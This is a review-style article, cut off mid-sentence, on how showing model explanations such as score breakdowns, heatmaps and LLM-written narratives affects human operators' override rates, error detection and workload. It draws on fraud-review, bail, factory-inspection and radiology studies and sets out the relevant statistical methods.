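# Effects of showing model explanations to human operators on override rates and workload

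## What operators see and what counts as an override

Many organisations use predictive models to help staff decide individual cases, such as whether to let a card payment through, grant a loan, invite an applicant to an interview or order a further scan. The model produces a score or a recommendation, and an operator on staff makes or confirms the decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. Many of these tools also show an explanation, a display of reasons for the model's output in that case. Explanations may change how often operators override, whether they override the right cases, and how much work each decision takes.

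### One case, from score to decision

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, studied fraud review at a large online retailer, using the retailer's own model and professional fraud analysts. The model gives every purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves purchases that score under 500 (82.1 percent of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2 percent). The remaining 15 percent or so go to the analysts, along with some purchases that the retailer's rules send them regardless of score.

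Suppose a purchase scores 580. The analyst who opens it sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the device and location the order came from, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the purchase, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who investigates further or contacts the customer. Escalation is much more likely to end in the right decision but takes far more time. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs the retailer the goods and a surcharge from the card processor, while an honest customer who is blocked may buy elsewhere and not come back.

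When a fraud-detection system decides the easy cases alone, operators see only those in which the model is worst at separating fraud from honest purchases. Explanations can therefore affect operators' judgement only in these harder cases, and the override rate for them does not measure errors among the purchases that the system decided alone.

With other tools, a person reviews every case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reads the image and decides.

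### Kinds of explanation

The most common display for tabular data is the score breakdown, which shows how much each input contributed to the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues showed their analysts the six inputs with the largest contributions, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. Reason codes put the same information into stock phrases. For a later study of risk decisions, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) built a review screen that showed a bar chart of the four largest contributions beside short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". A fixed rule generated these statements from the chart's numbers.

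For images, the counterpart is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. A tool can also retrieve similar past cases and their outcomes for the operator to compare. Instead of adding a separate explanation, the organisation can use a model simple enough for the operator to follow the whole calculation, such as a points table or a short list of rules. Narrative explanations give a rationale in sentences, now usually written by a language model.

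These displays differ in how closely they are tied to the model. A readable model is its own explanation. Software computes score breakdowns, reason codes and most heatmaps by varying the model's inputs or tracing its internal calculations, so they describe the model's behaviour, under assumptions that the operator seldom sees. Some software picks similar cases by the model's own measure of likeness. Other software uses a measure that played no part in the score, so the cases it picks are useful background but explain nothing about the model. A narrative can be fluent text that isn't based on any calculation.

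Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the output and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output. Faithful and unfaithful explanations may look the same on the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues used this by giving analysts placebo explanations, some of which attributed the fraud score to details such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address.

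### The arithmetic of a score breakdown

Most score breakdowns use Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let F be the set of the model's d inputs, let S be any group of them, and let v(S) be the average score the model would give if it knew only the inputs in S. The contribution φ of input i is then

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

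where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The square bracket holds the change in the score when i joins the inputs already known. The weight w(S) is the share of all possible orders of adding inputs in which exactly the group S comes before i. So the formula averages each input's effect over all orders.

An example with two inputs shows how the method works. Suppose the score is 0.20 with no inputs known, 0.40 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.70 with both. If A is added first, it raises the score by 0.20, and B then raises it by 0.30. If B is added first, it raises the score by 0.10, and A then raises it by 0.40. Averaging over the two orders gives A a contribution of 0.30 and B a contribution of 0.20. These sum to 0.50, the difference between the starting and final scores. The bars on the chart always add up in this way, which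 explains much of the method's appeal.

The same example shows how the chart can mislead an operator who uses it to decide on an override. If the operator knows that B is a typing error, they would naturally subtract B's bar from the score, which gives 0.70 - 0.20 = 0.50. But the model's score with A alone is 0.40. A and B reinforce each other, and the formula splits their joint effect equally between them, which the chart doesn't show. With a cut-off at 0.45, the operator would be wrong about what the model would have recommended without B.

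Calculating a score as if the model "knew only" some of its inputs also requires a choice about the rest. The fraud model in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues expects 54 inputs and cannot run on three, so the software has to fill the gaps. It could use a fixed reference value, values from other customers at random, or values from customers who resemble this one. Each choice yields a different breakdown of the same score, and the study compared eight variants. The software also has to estimate the breakdown, because 54 inputs form about 18 quadrillion groups, too many for exact computation.

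### Explanations that a language model writes

Some narratives translate a score breakdown into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave language models the three largest Shapley values for a rejected applicant, along with the applicant's details and the typical values among accepted applicants. The scoring model had put one loan applicant at a 70 percent risk. In the narrative for that applicant, the main factor was the length of the loan, 48 months against an average of around 18 among approved applicants, followed by the checking account balance, while the credit history had counted in the applicant's favour. A layperson can follow this more easily than a table of contributions like +0.135.

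In such a text, the language model writes the sentences around the scoring model's numbers. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on credit, employment and education data and found plausible but false statements in the narratives, which particular input values tended to trigger. These narratives addressed applicants, but an operator who reads one has the same difficulty telling which parts come from the scoring model and which the language model invented. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each input's rank, direction and value from the narrative, then compares them with the original table. This catches a factor whose direction the text has reversed, but it cannot confirm a remark about why long loans tend to go bad, because the table doesn't contain that information.

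In other tools, the language model makes the recommendation itself and then explains it, so there is no breakdown to check the explanation against. Researchers disagree about the value of these self-explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely because a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it arrived at that answer.

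Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put the matter to a test. An observer sees a model's verdict on one patient and has to predict its verdict on a similar patient who differs in one or two details. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

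The gain from an explanation is the share of an observer's missing accuracy that it recovers, so an observer who goes from 80 to 84 percent correct has gained 4 of the 20 missing points, or 20 percent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, which is evidence against the claim that self-explanations draw on no inside information. However, between 5 and 15 percent of self-explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. The observers were also language models, so the result shows that the explanations contain information about the model's behaviour, but not whether a busy operator would extract it.

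### Counting overrides

Counting overrides requires two conventions. If a tool shows only a score, such as 580, the analyst must choose a cut-off above which the score counts as a recommendation to refuse. Escalated cases are counted separately because the operator makes no final decision on them. Every remaining case falls into one of four cells, defined by the model's recommendation and the operator's decision.

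| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance: the model's error stands |
| **Operator overrides** | Wrong override (underreliance) | Correct override |

The override rate is the bottom row as a share of all cases. The error detection rate is the share of the model's wrong recommendations, shown in the right-hand column, that the operator overrode. On yes-or-no decisions, an override always either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong decision, so final accuracy equals the model's accuracy plus (correct overrides − wrong overrides) / number of cases.

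The invented figures below assume 1,000 such cases, of which the model gets 850 right, and compare three groups of operators. The first group sees only the recommendation, the second also sees an explanation, and the third overrides as often as the first but is better at choosing which cases to override.

| | Recommendation only | With explanations | Same override rate, better choices |
|---|---|---|---|
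| Correct overrides (of 150 errors) | 90 | 60 | 120 |
| Wrong overrides (of 850 right recommendations) | 85 | 40 | 55 |
| Override rate | 17.5% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Error detection rate | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 85.5% | 87% | 91.5% |

Operators without explanations override often but gain little. They correct 90 of the model's errors and introduce 85 of their own, which leaves their accuracy half a point above that of the model alone. Operators with explanations override far less and reach 87 percent accuracy, but they let 90 of the model's errors through, compared with 60 for the first group. Their accuracy is higher only because they override fewer correct recommendations.

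In this example, the explanations add 30 missed errors and remove 45 wrong overrides. Accuracy rises, but the organisation is worse off if a missed error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrong override. The third column has the same override rate as the first, but its accuracy is six points higher. The override rate alone, or a change in it, is therefore a poor guide to whether operators are doing their job.

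Organisations nonetheless have the override rate to hand, because they can compute it from a log of recommendations and decisions. Filling in the four cells also requires the true answer for each case, which may not be known until a cardholder disputes a payment weeks later. If the purchase was declined, the answer may never be known, because there is no payment to dispute. The top left cell also combines operators who checked a correct recommendation with those who accepted it without checking.

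Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which human oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the model fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person finds the model's inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and model together do better than either alone, which requires appropriate reliance, meaning that the person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts right ones. In the second column of figures, error detection gets worse while joint performance, measured by accuracy, improves slightly. Two studies of the same explanation can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one reports error detection and the other accuracy.

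### Why organisations show explanations

The reasons for showing operators explanations seem plausible. Amarasinghe and colleagues set out to test whether explanations would draw analysts' attention to the relevant data, help them confirm or override the score, and make them confident enough to escalate less. Developers hope that staff will trust a model if they can see the basis for its output. Operators who must answer for a refusal also want a way to justify it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that organisations regard explanations as indispensable for oversight, often without evidence that they work. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for the outcome without giving them the means to prevent harm.

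European law also gives providers a reason to show explanations. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, which include CV-sorting software and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The credit-scoring entry expressly excludes fraud detection, so the retailer's tool would probably not count as high-risk. Under the oversight duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. Article 14 does not require an explanation of each recommendation, but it gives available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what may help with interpretation,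 and an explanation panel is an obvious way to show a willingness to comply.

The duty does not apply to anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set the start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

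It is doubtful how much the duty will achieve. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Separately, Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in it. An organisation that has to produce this explanation for an applicant has little reason to withhold it from its own staff.

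### Four views of the effect

Some researchers hold that explanations help operators catch the model's errors, because operators can see when its reasons don't fit the case. Others hold that explanations raise acceptance even when the model is wrong, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found this. A third group worries that operators who can understand a model overrule it too often, replacing sound recommendations with their own worse judgement. A fourth view is that explanations change confidence and speed but leave decisions much the same. In 3,735 case reviews, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found greater confidence with several kinds of score breakdown but no reliable gain in accuracy with any of them.

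## How the effects are measured

Some of the disagreement between these views comes from how researchers measure the effect. Two studies of the same three fraud analysts at the same retailer reached different conclusions even about whether the fraud score alone made the analysts more accurate. Studies differ in who they compare with operators who see explanations, how they determine that a recommendation was wrong, and whether they measure errors, money or time.

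### The comparison that isolates an explanation

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, proposed testing operators in three stages. Operators decide some cases from the case data alone, others with the model's score added, and others with both the score and an explanation. Comparing the first two stages gives the effect of the score, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the explanation.

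Without a recommendation-only condition, a study cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it accompanies. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) tested a system that predicts dangerous drops in a patient's blood oxygen and shows which factors raise or lower the risk. Five anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk, with both the prediction and the explanation in about half of the cases and with neither in the rest. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that an anaesthetist gives a higher risk to a case that ended in low oxygen than to one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the system's help, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 for forecasts at the start of an operation, and from 0.66 to 0.78 for forecasts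 during it.

These are large gains, but the anaesthetists always received the risk figure and the explanation together. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the study therefore provides no evidence about what the explanation added. The system alone scored 0.83 and 0.81, so an anaesthetist who copied its figure would have done better on both tasks than the helped anaesthetists did. At the start of an operation, the explanation could have raised the score by 0.06, if anaesthetists with only the figure would have reached 0.70, or lowered it by 0.04, if they would have reached 0.80.

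The data-only condition also provides a baseline, because operators who never see a recommendation still disagree with it some of the time. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment at a random subset of bail hearings. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 24.5 percent of cases where it was available and 30.1 percent of cases where it was not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, an effect that can't be calculated from the override rate alone.

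A live tool can provide a similar baseline by recording the operator's own decision before showing the model's output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), suggests that auditors consider this. Recording the decision first can also affect the decision itself, since people who have to commit themselves first may think harder about the case.

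Any extra panel on the screen may affect operators, whatever it contains, for example by prompting a second look at the case or making the tool seem more scientific. Placebo explanations test for this. Besides the placebos built from irrelevant details, Amarasinghe and colleagues used a set that listed six randomly chosen model inputs. If operators decide the same way with real and placebo explanations, the content of the real ones made no difference to their decisions.

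A placebo of this kind is hard to disguise. The analysts rated the available information as much worse with a placebo than with no explanation, although they had the same data and score in both conditions. They had evidently noticed that the panel was poor, so the test was not blind in the way a drug trial is. Disguise is easier when a study compares genuine methods. Jesus and colleagues gave three kinds of score breakdown the same layout and wording, so that the analysts would respond to the content and not the design.

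### Randomising by case, by operator or by site

Researchers with few operators usually randomise by case. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran their study at a retailer that had only three analysts to review purchases. All three took part, and 500 purchases were randomly assigned to each of seven conditions. Every analyst worked in every condition, so an unusually quick or careless analyst affected all seven conditions.

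The drawback is that an operator who has read fifty explanations knows which inputs the model tends to weigh, and can use that knowledge on later cases shown without an explanation. This makes the effect of explanations look smaller than it is.

Both fraud studies avoided this problem by running the stages in a fixed order, with explanations last, so any effect of explanations is mixed up with the effects of practice, boredom and fatigue. The analysts in the later study were slower with the first kind of explanation they saw than with the random placebo, which came near the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations. Varying the order between operators would separate the effect of explanations from the effect of order, but three operators are too few to do this for seven conditions.

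Randomising by operator, so that each person works in only one condition, prevents spill-over from one case to the next. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) combined this approach with a comparison of the same clinicians' aided and unaided decisions. All the clinicians first decided three cases unaided. They were then randomly assigned to see either every AI prediction on the next six cases or only those that remained after the model withheld its inaccurate ones. Because the unaided cases always came first, practice effects could bias the comparison of aided with unaided decisions, but not the comparison between the two randomised groups.

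Colleagues also talk to each other, and a team leader may change the team's habits after seeing the new screen. Randomising by site, where a whole office or hospital gets the explanations or does not, deals with this. The price is statistical. Decisions by the same person or at the same site resemble each other, so each one adds less information than an independent decision would. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by

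design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per operator or site, and ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between operators or sites. Suppose 20 operators decide 100 cases each and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 5.95, so the 2,000 decisions are worth about 336 independent ones. With ten sites, 1,000 cases at each and a ρ of only 0.02, 10,000 decisions are worth about 477.

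Mixed-effects models build this resemblance into the analysis. A simple one for overrides is

log-odds of an override = a + b × explanation + u(operator) + w(case)

where "explanation" is 1 if the operator saw one and 0 otherwise, and b is its effect. The terms u and w let each operator and each case have its own tendency towards overrides, which the model treats as draws from bell curves. This stops 500 decisions by one person from counting as if 500 people had made them. A further term can let b differ between operators, since one may check every bar of a chart and another may never look at it.

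Three analysts are too few to estimate how much operators in general vary, so Amarasinghe and colleagues used ordinary regressions that controlled for each analyst. This is a sound way to measure what happened with these three analysts, but whether the result holds for another retailer's staff is a matter of judgement.

How precisely a study can measure the rate at which people catch errors depends more on the number of errors than on the number of cases. At the real fraud rate of 15 percent, 500 purchases contain about 75 frauds. With two groups of that size and a catch rate of around 40 percent in both, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points. A study could therefore find "no significant difference" even if the catch rate had fallen substantially.

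One remedy is to add more frauds to the sample. Jesus and colleagues used a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent, but analysts who mostly see honest customers may misjudge such a mix. Amarasinghe and colleagues went back to the real fraud rate, and they think the change may help explain why their results differed from those of the earlier study.

### Finding out which recommendations were wrong

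Experiments on past cases can use outcomes that are already known. In a live tool, disputes can take weeks to arrive, so an organisation that counts too early will record some approvals as correct that later turn into losses. Comparisons between groups need the same waiting time for every case before its outcome is counted.

Some decisions, such as whether a claim met the rules, have no later outcome to check them against. The organisation can instead ask a panel of experts who see neither the model's output nor the operator's decision, but their verdicts are also uncertain. When Jesus and colleagues gave the same purchases to all three analysts with only the case data, pairs of analysts agreed 77 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority of several experts is a better standard than one expert's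 opinion, but if the model was trained on experts' past decisions, a panel may approve the same mistakes the model learned from them.

Panels are expensive, so organisations tend to review only a sample of decisions. The EDPS warns that these reviews happen after the decisions have taken effect and miss errors outside the sample.

To measure overrides without waiting to find real errors, an organisation can insert cases in which it knows the recommendation is wrong and count how many of them operators override. EDPS describes a long-established version in baggage screening, where software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed the item. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

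Results from planted errors depend on how closely those errors resemble real ones. Crude errors make operators look better at catching errors than they are, and frequent ones make operators more suspicious than usual. Measuring a detection rate near 50 percent to within 10 points takes around 100 planted errors. Someone must also make sure that no planted recommendation harms a real customer.

Errors are hardest to measure when the decision itself prevents the outcome, as when a purchase is blocked or a judge does not release someone on a simple promise to return. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The number of honest customers blocked is unknown in every group, so the error rate is unknown too. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can still measure the difference in error rates between groups if they randomise by case.

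The argument is short. Every honest customer is either approved, which the organisation can observe, or blocked, which it cannot. Random assignment makes the total share of honest customers the same in both groups, apart from chance. So if one group approves more honest customers, it must block fewer by the same amount:

change in honest customers blocked = −(change in honest customers approved)

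Suppose each group contains 1,000 purchases. Analysts without explanations approve 800, of which 40 are fraudulent and 760 are honest. Analysts with explanations approve 820, of which 50 are fraudulent and 770 are honest. The explanations lead to ten more missed frauds and ten fewer blocked honest customers, so the total number of wrong decisions stays the same. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many honest customers either group blocked.

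This method works only if the display affects the outcome only through the operator's decision, and if what operators see in one case does not influence their next decision. To make the second condition more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to first arrests. Their trial compared a recommendation with no recommendation, but the same reasoning applies to an explanation. The method gives only differences between groups, so researchers cannot use it to fill in the four cells of correct and wrong overrides for either group.

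### Better discrimination or a changed willingness to override

When override rates change, operators may have become better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or they may have become more or less willing to override anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint signal, separates these possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to human oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

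Suppose that each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the operator, who overrides it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the error detection rate and F is the share of right recommendations that the operator overrides, then

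d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when language models act. A positive c means caution, which here is a reluctance to override.

Applied to the invented example of 1,000 cases, the formulas give these values:

| | Recommendation only | With explanations | Same override rate, better choices |
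|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate (H) | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Right recommendations overridden (F) | 10% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.42 | 2.36 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Final accuracy | 85.5% | 87% | 91.5% |

The operators with explanations were slightly worse at telling the model's errors from its correct recommendations, but they were more reluctant to override. If the recommendation-only group had kept its sensitivity of 1.53 and moved its criterion to 0.96, it would have made about 64 correct and 36 wrong overrides, for an accuracy of 87.8 percent. An instruction to override less often could therefore have improved accuracy slightly more than the explanations did.

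The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the general rule. If only mistakes carry a cost, the rule reduces to

β* = (right recommendations / wrong recommendations) × (cost of a wrong override / cost of a missed error)

and the best criterion is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′. When both mistakes cost the same, the best criterion for the recommendation-only group is about 1.13, so its members override far too readily. When a missed error costs three times as much, the best criterion is about 0.41, and they are close to it at 0.51. The greater reluctance of the group with explanations is then a fault.

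When each operator sees few model errors, detection rates of 0 or 100 percent are common, and z is then infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so an operator who catches six out of six gets 6.5/7, or 93 percent. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally for right and wrong recommendations, but a single pair of rates is not enough to check this.

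In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reanalyse ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. They counted following correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34 percent of cases where it was right and 20 percent where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.43.

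Four of the datasets also included explanations, covering 16 conditions and 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either sensitivity or willingness to accept advice. This is evidence against a general effect of explanations on sensitivity, but the evidence is weaker for professional operators because dermatologists made only 1,740 of those decisions.

### What the mistakes cost

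Accuracy treats a missed $20 fraud, a missed $2,000 fraud and a blocked customer as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = [Σ (β + δλ) × v over honest purchases blocked + Σ α × v over frauds approved] / Σ (1 + λ) × v over all honest purchases

Here v is the value of a purchase. The customer's expected future business, λ, is 3 times that value. A blocked customer has a 0.5 chance (β) of abandoning the purchase and a 0.1 chance (δ) of leaving for good. The weight α sets the cost of an approved fraud at 3 times its value, to account for both the immediate loss and the risk of attracting more fraud.

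Blocking an honest $100 purchase costs (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80, while approving a $100 fraud costs $300. An honest $100 purchase is worth $400 in possible revenue. Suppose two analysts each review 100 purchases of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent, so the possible revenue is $34,000. The first analyst approves eight frauds and blocks eight honest customers, for an accuracy of 84 percent. The loss is $3,040, and the PDR (the loss divided by possible revenue) is 8.9 percent. The second approves only four frauds but blocks 16 honest customers. This analyst is less accurate, at 80 percent, but loses the retailer less money, with a loss of $2,480 and a PDR of 7.3 percent.

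The weights come partly from transaction records and partly from the analysts' opinions, so Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the calculation over a range of values, including fraud costs from one to six times the purchase. Their comparisons between conditions came out the same way. They also assumed that a senior analyst always decides correctly and takes ten minutes. An analyst who escalated every case would have a perfect PDR of zero, so PDR makes sense only alongside a measure of time. PDR also doesn't show whether a costly decision followed the model or overrode it, so it cannot replace the four cells.

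### Simulated operators

Because experiments with professionals are slow and expensive, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, first simulated the fraud analysts. For each condition, they trained a separate machine-learning model to predict fraud from the information the analysts had seen: the purchase details, the score and any explanation. They trained each model on 1,000 purchases and tested it on 500 others. A lower PDR with the explanation than without it would suggest that the explanation contains usable information.

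The PDR was 7.1, 8.1 and 10.3 percent with three kinds of score breakdown and 9.7 percent without any. The margins of error overlapped, so the simulation, like the human experiment, found no clear difference. But the simulated analysts predicted the real analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the original fraud score did.

Simulation may help researchers discard unpromising explanations before they recruit anyone, although one matching null result is weak evidence that it can. Even if a simulation shows a benefit, a hurried analyst may not find the useful information. Simulation also doesn't measure how long the work takes or how tiring it is.

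### Workload

Handling time is the easiest measure of workload to log, but it includes time lost to slow connections and interruptions as well as time spent thinking. Jesus and colleagues call it the most volatile of their measures. A few very long cases can also raise the average, so the median is worth reporting too.

The clock normally stops when an operator escalates a case, which hides the senior reviewer's work. Adding that work back gives

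total time per case = handling time + escalation rate × senior reviewer's time

Suppose explanations cut handling time from 60 to 55 seconds but raise escalations from 2 to 4 percent, and a senior review takes 600 seconds. Average total time per case then rises from 72 to 79 seconds. The escalation rate alone does not show whether the escalated cases needed a senior reviewer. Operators may escalate fewer cases because they are justifiably confident or because they are careless.

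Throughput, the number of cases completed per hour, matters to managers because a small drop can lengthen queues when staff are already busy. On a quiet day it mostly reflects how many cases arrived. Operators can also raise their throughput by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

The most common questionnaire for measuring how demanding work feels is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which the US space agency developed in the 1980s. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they performed. In the original version, they also choose the more important item in each of the 15 possible pairs, and the number of times they choose an item becomes its weight. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings equally.

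An operator might rate mental demand at 70, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 60, effort at 65, frustration at 55 and poor performance at 40. The plain average is 50. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the same order, the score is 62, mainly because physical demand has zero weight. Scores are comparable only if researchers calculate them the same way. Operators usually answer after a whole session, so the index misses brief peaks. It also cannot separate useful effort from wasted effort. An operator who reads explanations carefully and catches more errors may report a higher load than one who ignores them.

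Researchers often ask operators how useful an explanation was or how much they trust the model. Jesus and colleagues asked about usefulness only after cases with explanations, so they had no baseline. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked about confidence and information quality in every condition, and found that confidence rose with explanations but escalations did not fall. Such ratings are worth collecting because operators who dislike a display may stop looking at it. But the ratings cannot show whether the display improved decisions, since an operator who sees an explanation doesn't know what they would have decided without it.

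## The view that explanations help operators catch the model's errors

A bare score gives an operator little to check. An analyst who doubts a fraud score of 580, for example, can only set their own judgement against the number. Supporters of explanations argue that showing what the model relied on lets the operator compare it with the case. The operator then keeps the recommendation if the reasons fit and overrides it if the model relied on irrelevant or misread information.

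Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, used this argument to predict that experts who see a score and an explanation will follow the model more often when it is right, and overrule it more often when it is wrong, than experts who see only a score. If the model is accurate, most possible overrides would reject a correct prediction, so the override rate should fall while the error detection rate rises.

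### Factory inspectors and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues first tested these predictions at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021. Forty-eight workers, with almost 14 years' experience on average, each inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject all the boards. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of suspected faults.

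In 2024 the researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, and seven of the X-rays did. Again everyone saw a score, and one randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. In both experiments the score-only group saw the model's recommendation with no explanation.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
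|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the model alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of sound boards that they approved. Workers with only the score did worse than the model alone. With heatmaps, 73 percent of the workers beat the model, and they took no longer over each board.

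The factory results match both predictions. The figures imply that heatmaps cut the override rate from about 8.5 to 3.8 percent and made workers much better at choosing when to override. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 2.6 to 4.1, while the criterion hardly changed.

The radiologists' results match only the first prediction. With heatmaps they made fewer wrong overrides, which raised their balanced accuracy, but they also overruled a smaller share of the model's errors. Their d′ rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9, while their criterion rose from 0.20 to 0.45. So the heatmaps mostly made the radiologists more willing to accept the model's predictions, rather than better at catching its errors. This helped because the model was usually right.

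Both error detection rates are based on very few errors. The model's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on five of the 200 boards, passing two defective ones and flagging three sound ones, and on five of the 50 X-rays. The factory workers' gain of 10.5 percentage points therefore amounts to about half a board per worker, and the radiologists' loss to about a third of an X-ray each. Everyone in an experiment saw the same five errors, so a different five could have given different results. The improvement in following correct predictions is better supported, because it comes from 195 boards and 45 X-rays.

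Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory task to online workers with no experience of circuit boards. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. This suggests that the heatmaps helped mainly by showing people which spot to compare with the reference picture, a comparison that takes little expertise. A lung lesion is harder to recognise, even for someone who knows where to look.

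### When a check is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest why explanations help in some tasks and not in others. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse, and some researchers attributed this to fixed habits of mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose, not always consciously, between accepting a recommendation and making the effort to check it. Explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

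The researchers state the account in words, but a simple inequality captures it. A check is worth making when

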